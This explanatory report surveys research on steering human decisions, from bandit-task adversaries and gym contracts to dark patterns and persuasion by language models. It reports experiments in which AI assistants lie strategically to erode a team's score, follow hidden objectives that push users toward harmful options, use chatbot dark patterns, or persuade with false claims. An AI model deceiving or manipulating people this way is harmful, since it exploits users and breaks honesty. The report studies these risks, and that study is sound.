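There is independent evidence that the selection of participants matters. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) examined the large online dataset that Peterson and colleagues had used to train their network of risky choice. Even when one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect, participants' choices were closer to an even split than in other data. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to noisier decisions. A network trained on the choices of inattentive people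 will predict how inattentive people choose, so a planner that relies on it may misjudge anyone who is concentrating.

A manipulator can reduce these errors by recording how people respond, retraining the model and trying again. Dezfouli and colleagues conjecture that this process would often produce the behaviour the manipulator wants. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes a similar cycle with a benign goal. The researchers trained virtual players to imitate people in an investment game, then trained an AI system to share out the proceeds so as to win the most votes from those players. They tested the system on new people, whose choices they could then use to improve the virtual players.

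Researchers at Google DeepMind have used simulated people to promote cooperation. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained networks to act like players of a trust game, then trained a planner to maximise the group's total return. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner in simulation to recommend which members of a group should be linked. The 13 groups that received its recommendations, of 208 people in total, ended with an average cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links never changed. The planner kept uncooperative people in the group and moved them to positions where they became more cooperative. A model of people can therefore be good enough to steer whole groups, at least in games with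 simple rules.

### Models against intuitions

The studies above compare good models with poor ones, but a manipulator could also rely on a shrewd idea about people instead of a model. Dan and Loewenstein organised the Choice Engineering Competition to find out which approach works better. They distinguish choice architecture, which shapes behaviour using qualitative principles such as the power of first impressions, from choice engineering, which uses a model that predicts the size of each effect.

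The competition used the bandit task, with 100 trials and 25 rewards for each option. In the static track, entrants submitted one fixed list of rewards for everyone. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such lists, too many to test on people, so entrants had to search them with a model or pick one by intuition. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that set the next rewards based on what the person had done so far. Dan and Loewenstein also gave entrants data from 400 people to tune their models. The competition tested the entries on 3,521 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person faced a single entry, and the organisers assigned more people to the entries that were doing well.

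Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach, and call this a proof of concept for using quantitative models to engineer behaviour. According to *Beyond intuition*, a Hebrew University press release about the work, the most effective schedule was based on CATIE. Plonsky had designed this model with the psychologist Ido Erev.

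CATIE combines four tendencies, Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. People sometimes follow a recent trend in their rewards, sometimes repeat their last choice and sometimes explore. Otherwise, they pick the option that has given the highest average reward in similar circumstances, such as after the same recent run of outcomes. Once these tendencies are quantified, a computer can simulate how people would respond to a list of rewards and search for the list that draws them most strongly to the target. The same model had been a poor guide to Q-learners in the 2019 simulations, so its success with people is further evidence that people don't learn as Q-learners do.

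However, the largest effect in the competition came from an entry built on intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry, an algorithm called RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, the idea came from informal tests on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic of the rewards. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stick with an option that seems to have one.

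RaCaS therefore rewards choices of the target at regular intervals, which gradually lengthen as the person keeps choosing it. If the person tries the other option, RaCaS stops this pattern and resumes it only when they have settled on the target again. It assigns the other option's rewards to trials where the person seems committed to the target, and leaves any remaining ones until the end.

The designers entered two slightly different versions of RaCaS, and people chose the target 70.4% of the time with one and 69.2% with the other. The average across the 262 people who faced either version was 69.8%, or 1.16 standard deviations above an even split. These people earned about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. RaCaS was the most effective entry, and the people who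 faced it generally earned less than those who faced other entries.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that a qualitative understanding of a human tendency can beat formal models, and that models based solely on learning from rewards may be incomplete. The organisers drew almost the opposite lesson from the same competition. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the competition had two tracks. The organisers' conclusion about choice engineering seems to concern the static track, which they describe in a 2023 preprint that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite, while RaCaS competed in the dynamic track.

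Neither track settles the question. In the static track, the RaCaS team entered schedules designed by intuition. The best of these reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner according to *Behind RaCaS*, so the best model had at most a small advantage over good intuition. In the dynamic track, RaCaS could respond to each person's choices, which no static entry could do. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, that ability alone added about 6 percentage points, roughly the difference between the team's best static schedule and RaCaS. Adapting could therefore explain most of RaCaS's lead over the static entries, including the one based on CATIE. A fair contest would compare RaCaS with an equally adaptive algorithm built on CATIE.

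The closest thing to such a contest is a comparison between RaCaS and the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built for people. Both had the same task and the same limit on rewards, and their participants came from the same marketplace for the same pay. The adversary, a neural network that learned from hundreds of people, got 70%. This was practically the same as RaCaS, a rule that two students thought up by watching their colleagues. The two were never tested in the same experiment, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

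It is also uncertain whether regularity made RaCaS work. Like the neural adversary, RaCaS hid the other option's rewards, so people who tried that option often found nothing. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people neglected the other option, which allowed the algorithm to hide more of its rewards, which made the option look even worse. This would steer a learner toward the target even if the learner had no preference for patterns. To measure the effect of regularity, researchers would have to compare RaCaS with a version that hid rewards equally well but rewarded choices of the target irregularly. The designers also acknowledge that they can't tell whether people liked the predictability itself or the feeling of control that came with it.

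### Steering people through an AI adviser

In the bandit task, the adversary controls the rewards. A manipulator in ordinary life often controls much less, perhaps only what an adviser tells someone before they decide. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested how much a learned model of behaviour could help such a manipulator. Participants made judgements with the help of an AI system in four tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it.

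Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. They then searched for explanations that, according to this model, would make a particular decision more likely. They left the recommendations unchanged, and the scores in each altered explanation had to add up in favour of the AI system's recommendation. They needed access only to the model of the system's users, not to the system itself.

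In the harmful version, the altered explanations were designed to bias people against a group, for instance by getting them to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. Fairness was measured by the gap between groups in false positives and in false negatives. Compared with people who saw genuine explanations, participants made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks, though on only one of the two measures in each. In the benign version, the altered explanations encouraged people to accept recommendations that were probably right and reject those that were probably wrong. Accuracy rose in three tasks but did not rise significantly in the fourth, detecting toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

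Li and Yin did not compare their altered explanations with ones distorted by hand. Someone without a model might have done as well by exaggerating whichever features pointed to the desired decision. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones, which Li and Yin take as a sign that people generally can't detect the manipulation. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so none could compare the two. The benign version helped people decide well, but it also misled them about why the AI system had made its recommendation.

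*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing a better and a worse model of the same people. In the study, 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it used a model of how the students' trust would change to decide whether to lie in each round. The model came from the psychology of trust for twelve teams and was a neural network fitted to data for the other thirteen.

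The psychological model builds trust from a count of successes and failures. In its basic form, before Musaffar and colleagues adapted it to teams, expected trust is

(1 + as) / (2 + as + bf)

Here s is the number of right answers the person has seen, f is the number of wrong ones, and a and b measure how strongly each affects trust. If a and b are both 1, trust in an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones is 9/12, or 0.75. Another wrong answer lowers it to 9/13, or 0.69. The neural network had no such formula built in and used only the last five rounds.

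The network predicted how students would share out their points better than the psychological model did. The psychological model was less accurate than assuming that everyone got an equal share. The attacker that used the network also lowered teams' scores more than the attacker that used the psychological model (p < 0.05). The first attacker's effect was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the second's was not (p = 0.12).

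This is the most direct evidence from real people that better prediction brings more control, but the attackers differed in other ways. The attacker with the network aimed to minimise the team's score and planned five rounds ahead. The attacker with the psychological model aimed to maximise the damage relative to a team without an assistant, with an extra penalty term in its objective, and planned for the whole game. These design choices may explain some of the difference in results. Differences between the teams may also explain some of it, since each attacker was tested on only 12 or 13 teams.

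The students did notice that something was wrong. Teams that faced the attacker with the network gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers as the rounds went on, although the attacker had done much of its damage by then. *Position* (2025) argues that attacks through an AI adviser are self-limiting, because a few conspicuous mistakes are enough to destroy people's trust, and an adviser nobody trusts has no influence. The trivia game made mistakes easy to spot by revealing the correct answer after every round. People in the bandit task got no such warning, since they never saw the rewards they had missed. Musaffar and colleagues add that their attacker also depended on the correct answers being revealed, because its model requires data on who was right. They believe that this and other limits would make it largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

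### From pennies to real stakes

Participants in the bandit experiments received $0.40 for taking part and 1 cent for each reward. For people who faced RaCaS, the difference between choosing evenly and favouring one side was worth about 3 cents. They might have been harder to steer if more money had been at stake.

However, higher stakes don't reliably reduce people's errors. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes of several reasoning tasks a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. One bias they tested was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a person's estimate. The 1,236 participants, all college students in Nairobi, took 40% longer to respond when the stakes were very high, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Effort may help more in a bandit task, because someone who cared about the money could keep testing the neglected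 option and find rewards that the adversary tried to hide. The bandit experiments didn't vary the pay, so they can't show whether people would do this.

The laboratory also gives a manipulator unusual control. People in these tasks could not look elsewhere, ask a friend or find out what they had missed. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast RaCaS's effect of 1.16 standard deviations with the average effect of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented. A meta-analysis estimated that average at 0.04 after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Some commercial settings are closer to the laboratory than the settings of typical nudges are. A game or a social media feed determines what its user sees next, records every response and can keep adjusting for far longer than 100 trials.

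Finally, people in the bandit task started with no reason to prefer either square. In the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, adding 0.85 to an option's value raises the probability of choosing it from 50% to 70%. With the same increase, someone who would otherwise pick the alternative 80% of the time would still pick the alternative 63% of the time. The bandit results are therefore good evidence that a manipulator can tip choices between options that people value about equally, but much weaker evidence that the same methods could overturn a firm preference.

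## What have businesses done with the findings of behavioural economics?

Businesses steer people's choices for far larger sums than the few cents at stake for participants in the bandit experiments, and they have done so for much longer than AI researchers have studied the subject. Some of what they know comes from behavioural economics, which uses psychology to explain how people's decisions differ from those of the consistent, well-informed chooser in standard economics. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) traces the field largely to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented how people misjudge probabilities, and to economists such as Richard Thaler who built on their work. Other economists then asked what a profit-seeking firm would do with customers who make predictable mistakes.

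### A contract priced around a mistake

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. At two of the clubs, people could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or a monthly contract for $70 to $85 with no charge per visit. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing.

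Members who paid the full monthly fee visited an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. 80% of them would have paid less for the same visits with passes. They spent an average of $1,423 over a whole membership, and passes would have saved them $614.

A gym contract at $80 a month is cheaper than $10 passes for anyone who makes more than eight visits a month. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked gym-goers how often they expected to go in the coming month, and the average answer was 9.5 times. At that rate, a visit costs $8.42 and the contract saves $15 a month. But club members went an average of 4.17 times a month. At that rate, a visit costs $19.18 and the contract costs $38.30 a month more than passes would. Members also waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit before their contracts ended. Someone who goes 4.17 times a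 month for nine months, then stops and takes that long to cancel, pays about $905 for visits that would have cost $375 with passes.

The gym earns extra income because customers expect to visit 9.5 times a month but visit only 4.17 times. A customer who forecast correctly would buy passes, and the gym would earn $41.70 a month from them instead of $80.

The forecasts are the weakest part of this evidence, because they came from a survey of 48 people in a shopping mall, not from the members whose visits the clubs recorded. But a later trial found a similar gap between forecasts and visits in the same group of people. According to Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, 836 new gym members predicted on average that they would go three times a week, and after eight weeks they were going about once a week.

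Some people may choose a flat fee to encourage themselves to exercise, since each visit is then free. That could explain why they pay so much per visit, but someone who understood their own weakness that well would not expect 9.5 visits or pay for two idle months. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, though they admit that pressure from sales staff could account for most of their findings.

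The clubs also sold an annual contract, which cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year unless the member signed up again. Over their whole membership, people who started on this contract paid about what they would have paid using passes, though they too paid more than $15 a visit in the first year. Monthly members paid extra to be able to leave, but were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Keener gym-goers tended to choose the annual contract, which may partly explain why annual members lost less money, but DellaVigna and Malmendier also credit the automatic expiry.

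The monthly contract would also mislead a preference learner. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that an observer who assumed that monthly members forecast their attendance accurately would have concluded that they go at least twice a week.

The most profitable contract depends on the mistake customers make. In *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, Triviza (2024) considers customers who don't foresee that using a product now will make them want more of it later. The most profitable contract for them has a fixed fee, with the first units priced below cost and later units above cost, a pattern Triviza calls "bargain then rip-off". For customers who do foresee this, the most profitable contract is an ordinary fixed fee plus a price per unit.

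### Why a competitor may not warn the customer

Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), show why a firm may not try to win over a rival's overpaying customers by explaining their mistake and offering a better deal. They study shrouded attributes, which are features such as fees and add-on prices that a firm hides although it could reveal them at almost no cost. For example, ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life, but only 3% of owners in one survey said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

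If every customer reasoned carefully, hiding a price would backfire, because customers would assume a hidden price was high. Gabaix and Laibson therefore suppose that some customers are "myopic" and don't think about add-ons when they choose a product.

In their main example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Once there, guests spend another $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and tells everyone what Hilton is doing.

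A guest who hears this can still book Hilton for $80, bring a mobile phone and take taxis. If they would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, the stay effectively costs them $90, which is less than Transparent's $100. Transparent has educated Hilton's customers but hasn't won any of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

The result depends on how many guests are myopic. Suppose three quarters are. Hilton then earns an average of only $15 per guest from extras, so it must charge $85 for the room. Myopic guests pay $105 in total, while aware guests pay $85 and accept $10 of inconvenience to avoid the extras. Aware guests still prefer Hilton to Transparent, and myopic guests subsidise them. If fewer than half the guests were myopic, the room would cost more than $90 and aware guests would do better at Transparent. Honest advertising can also work when extras are hard to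 avoid. If the inconvenience were worth $18 and three quarters of guests were myopic, aware guests would switch to Transparent.

Hilton makes no more than a normal profit in any of these cases. Competition forces it to return what it earns from the mistake to customers through cheap rooms, but doesn't correct the mistake, and the customers who keep making it pay the most.

Gabaix and Laibson find the same pattern in financial services. A fund manager who told clients that picking stocks doesn't work, and that fees are what matters, would send them to cheap index funds, which make little profit. Gabaix and Laibson offer a theory with illustrations and do not measure how many markets work this way. But they do answer the claim that firms can't profit from human error for long because a competitor will always expose them.

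### Market manipulation and better data

The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued more generally in 1999 that, once we accept that people err systematically, it follows that "others will exploit those tendencies for gain" (quoted in Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*). They called this market manipulation. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller similarly argued in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools* that if a human weakness offers a profit, some firm in a free market will take it. On this view, the people running these firms need not be unusually greedy, since a firm that holds back can lose business to rivals that exploit the weakness.

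Ryan Calo argued in 2014 that digital markets make the problem worse. According to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), he pointed out that an online seller can record what customers do, design every step of their interaction with the shop and initiate contact with them. A planner with a model of human bias would want these abilities.

The same data could help a seller recommend better products. Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of when data helps users and when it harms them. In the model, a platform offers a user one of several products, each either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). A bad product eventually produces bad news, such as a fault, but some bad products are "glossy", which hides the bad news for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to mobile games that win players over with sophisticated graphics and easy early success. Gloss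 wears off at a rate ρ (rho), so it lasts longer when ρ is low. Users know that glossy products exist but don't realise that the platform can use data from similar customers to tell which products are glossy.

Suppose the user thinks products A and B each have an even chance of being good, and that half of all bad products, but no good ones, are glossy. The platform's data show that A is glossy, and therefore bad, and that B is not glossy. Of four typical products, two are good, one is bad and glossy, and one is bad but not glossy. Ruling out the glossy one leaves B with a two-in-three chance of being good. The platform charges what the user believes a product is worth, which is 0.50 for either.

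If gloss lasts for years, the platform will offer A. A is worthless, but the user gets no bad news about it and grows more confident, so the price rises from 0.50 towards 0.67. B would be better for the user, but it has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and the platform could no longer sell it once the user found out. If gloss wears off in days, A will soon disappoint, so the platform will offer B. The user then starts by paying 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average. Without the data, the platform could not tell A from B, and the user would break even on average. Better data raises the platform's profits in both cases.

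When gloss lasts, a wider range of products can make users worse off. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy. The chance of having at least one glossy product to offer is 44% with two products and 94% with ten.

These conclusions depend on users never suspecting what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that users who treated every unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation could stop the platform from using its data at all. The model also can't show how long gloss lasts in real markets, which probably varies a great deal. A buyer soon discovers that a cheap umbrella leaks, but may take years to notice that a pension charges too much.

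### Dark patterns and sludge

Dark patterns are interfaces designed to get users to do what they would not choose if they understood it. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Sludge is friction, such as having to write a letter to cancel a gym membership, that makes it hard for people to do what is good for them. The table lists some common tactics and the errors they exploit. It draws on Mathur and colleagues and on Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter from Brignull's book.

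| Tactic | What the customer meets | Error it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | A box already ticked for an extra or for tracking | People tend to keep the default |
| Inflated starting price | A high "original" price beside a discount | The first number anchors their judgement |
| Decoy | An option nobody wants, added to make another look good | They judge options by comparison |
| False scarcity | A discount that seems about to end but starts again | They value what seems scarce |
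| False popularity | Invented testimonials, or reviews with the bad ones held back | They follow other people |
| Late charges | Fees that appear on the last page | They hate to waste effort already spent |
| Shaming | A refusal worded to embarrass whoever clicks it | Wording changes their choice |
| Sludge | Joining takes a click, cancelling takes a letter | They put off immediate effort |

Some of these tactics would also work on people without any bias. A false statement about how many items are left can mislead a perfectly rational shopper.

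To find out how common dark patterns are, Mathur and colleagues built a program that visited some 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites, put items in the basket and went on to the checkout. The program grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers inspected the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the total. On 183 of the sites, the patterns were outright deceptive. Mathur and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the program read only text and missed tricks that rely on colour or layout.

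These counts don't measure how much dark patterns change what people do. In an experiment published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people a made-up identity-protection service and let them believe that their own money was at stake. Mild dark patterns doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones about quadrupled it, according to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about Strahilevitz's research. *Dark patterns in online shopping* reports that every dark pattern tested made people buy more impulsively, though the shop was hypothetical.

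An experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's can't show which of the extra customers made a mistake, since a few might have been glad to have the service. To avoid this problem in a follow-up study, Strahilevitz and other colleagues asked more than 1,700 people to join a realistic but fake video-streaming site and make six choices about privacy. Some participants saw ordinary pages, while others faced repeated requests to reconsider, less visible information, unhelpful defaults or extra clicks. Half of the participants were told to choose the most private option every time, so any less private choice they made was an error. The dark patterns led people to give up more privacy, including those told to protect it. The effects appeared across income, age, sex and education groups.

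Defaults can have a much larger effect when people have no particular goal in mind. Deceptive Design describes a study by Chile's consumer agency in which over 70,000 people saw different requests for permission to track them with cookies. The share who refused was 86 percentage points higher when refusal was the default than when consent was. So many people accepted whatever was already selected that few can have had a strong view. This fits the bandit experiments, which also showed large effects on people with little reason to prefer either option.

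Dark patterns have since appeared in chatbots, where they can include favouring the developer's own products or encouraging the user to keep talking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites DarkBench, a set of tests in which roughly half of the test conversations across 14 language models contained dark patterns. The proportion in everyday use could be quite different. *AI Watchdog* also cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them, and that dark patterns also work on AI agents browsing the web. Shopping through an agent may therefore not protect people from these designs.

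### Testing instead of understanding

Businesses often use trial and error to find out which designs work, without any model of human bias. In an A/B test, a business shows visitors different versions of a web page at random and keeps whichever earns the most.

The UK government ran a test of this kind in 2013, for a public purpose. After people renewed their vehicle tax online, they saw one of eight pages inviting them to become organ donors. The most successful page asked whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, and 3.2% of the people who saw it registered, compared with 2.3% for the plainest page. More than a million people took part, so even this small difference was easy to detect.

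The government's behavioural team attributed the result to reciprocity, the feeling that we should return favours. But the test compared whole pages, so it can't show whether people felt an obligation, imagined themselves ill or noticed the extra sentence. Someone designing a different page for a different audience would therefore have to test again.

A/B tests can only compare versions that somebody has thought of, and psychology is a good source of ideas. Deceptive Design describes a company that publishes a library of cognitive biases as suggestions for A/B tests, without mentioning how the resulting designs might affect customers. Once a test shows that one design is more profitable, the business will probably adopt it without asking whether users understand what they are agreeing to.

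Many shops don't have to run the tests themselves, because they can install ready-made dark patterns from outside companies without needing a theory of their customers or data about them. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 such companies, two of which openly advertised deceptive messages.

Firms rarely explain how they arrived at a design, so it is hard to say how much commercial manipulation relies on learned models. Most of the tactics in the table seem to need very little modelling, since the same ticked box or countdown can work on almost everyone. Learned models matter more when a platform must choose among thousands of products or videos for each of its millions of users. It can't test every combination, so it has to predict each person's response from the behaviour of similar people. Acemoglu and colleagues give their platform this advantage.

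Such a platform, like the smart pantry that learned to stock more Doritos, doesn't need a theory of human error. If it learns to recommend whatever brings in the most money over time, it will favour superficially appealing products when their appeal lasts, unless the firm also tracks something like regret or complaints.

### Does treating customers well pay?

Defenders of behavioural design can reply that most of it helps customers. A truthful warning that a train is nearly full is useful to someone who has to travel that day, and honest reviews save people a lot of work. Mathur and colleagues themselves say most features that encourage impulse buying, such as free returns or several photographs of a product, are not dark patterns. Even the gyms sent annual members a reminder a month before their contracts ran out, although the purpose was to get them to renew.

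Exploiting customers may also hurt the firms that do it. Gabaix and Laibson cite an argument by Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff that high add-on prices are partly a mistake by firms, which would earn more in the long run from low add-on prices and a good reputation.

This is plausible where customers discover the harm quickly and blame the firm for it. Acemoglu and colleagues' model supports this, because its platforms serve users well when a product's gloss wears off quickly. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* adds that the result is the same whether the gloss fades or users correct their own misunderstanding.

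Reputation protects customers much less when they don't notice the harm or blame themselves for it. A gym member who pays $19 a visit may well blame their own laziness and recommend the gym to a friend. Hilton's guests stay even after they learn about the extras, because the rooms are cheap. Mathur and colleagues also found that the more popular shopping sites were more likely to use dark patterns. Popular sites may have more staff to design and test dark patterns, so this doesn't show that the patterns made them popular. But if customers were punishing these sites, it wasn't enough to end the sites' lead.

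## Do language models persuade by exploiting known weaknesses?

Unlike a shopping site, which shows much the same page to everyone, a language model can answer each person's doubts as they come up. It has also learned from a vast amount of text, presumably including much about psychology and salesmanship. Such a system may therefore change minds by finding people's weak points, but these facts alone don't show that it does.

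Knowing about human biases, having an accurate picture of a particular person, and being persuasive are different abilities, and a language model may have one without the others. A leaflet with good evidence can change minds without any model of the reader, and many people can list biases but aren't persuasive. Researchers have started to separate the three abilities by giving a model psychological tactics, or facts about the person, and checking whether it then persuades more.

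### A hidden objective, with and without psychology

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss decisions with one of three assistants, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told the neutral assistant to serve the user's interests. They gave the manipulative assistant a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third assistant had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

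Some participants made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness trackers included one that looked like a scam and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the user's budget. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table gives the share of cases in which they switched to a harmful option.

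| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Sabour and colleagues measured these differences with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Both manipulative assistants differed from the neutral one by 0.64 to 0.68, but from each other by at most 0.06. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial rates, 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one, but the reported effect sizes match the rates in the table.)

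The list of tactics may have added nothing because the tactics came from published work and GPT-4o had already learned them. All three assistants could also see the participant's personality traits, and the researchers told both manipulative ones to consider the vulnerabilities that go with those traits. So the experiment shows that a list of tactics doesn't help an assistant that has already been told to consider vulnerabilities, but it can't show whether that instruction itself helps.

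Simply recommending a bad product might have worked as well as either assistant's psychological tactics, because the participants knew little about the unbranded products and the adviser seemed helpful. To find out, researchers would have to test an assistant that has the hidden objective but no personality data and no instruction to look for vulnerabilities. They would also need more participants, because with about 39 in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the tactics.

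Some results suggest that the tactics made a difference. In financial decisions, participants who had talked to the assistant with the list rated the best option 0.84 standard deviations lower than the neutral group did, compared with 0.59 for the other manipulative assistant. But in emotional decisions, the gap was smaller for the assistant with the list (0.54) than for the other one (0.66). The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. Among people making financial decisions, 28.9% of those who talked to the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% for the other manipulative assistant and none for the neutral one.

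All the choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by taking bad advice. Participants might have been more careful with their own money.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

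The researchers also varied the model, its instructions and what it knew about the person. The table shows how many points each change added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A trained predictor choosing the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| The same for commercial models | 0.63 |
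| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from general text.

The instruction to provide facts was one of eight that the researchers assigned at random. It was 27% more persuasive than the simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can". Two instructions based on psychological research did worse than the simplest one: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences in a sympathetic conversation. As in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, giving the model a technique from psychology did not help.

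The trained predictor is the part of this study closest to a bias model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built for the bandit task also used a model of people's responses to choose what they would see next. With the predictor's help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, moved people by about 9 points instead of 6. That roughly matched the older version of GPT-4o.

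So a learned model of people's responses does make a weak persuader stronger, but it isn't clear what the predictor had learned. In part, it favoured replies with more checkable claims, and conversations with its help contained 1.15 more claims on average. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only 0.35 of the 2.32 points, though the rate is only a correlation and may not apply to the predictor's choices. The predictor may also have learned to pick better arguments, or it may have learned something about people that has little to do with arguments.

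The number of claims mattered even more in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

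A debater's average reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while a model's had 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI system that beat them. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

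Psychological skill seems to have mattered less. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic questions instead of facts. These conversations changed no more minds than those that relied mainly on facts.

### Are facts a way round people's judgement?

The models' factual claims were often wrong. This makes their persuasion less reassuring than it might seem, even though giving people facts is the standard example of influence through reasons. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide information in the 2025 study, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to explain why it was persuasive. Another model, told to use fabricated information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

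In the 2026 study, true and false claims had about the same association with persuasive effect. People were hardly any more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false, and they could not have checked 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing. In both cases, people are responding to reasons, though the reasons may be false. The third possibility is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. That would be an exploitable weakness, because a persuader could use it for a weak case as easily as for a strong one. The data don't show which explanation is right. A researcher could test the third by padding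 a conversation with true but irrelevant claims. If these persuaded people as well as relevant claims did, the number of claims would explain the effect.

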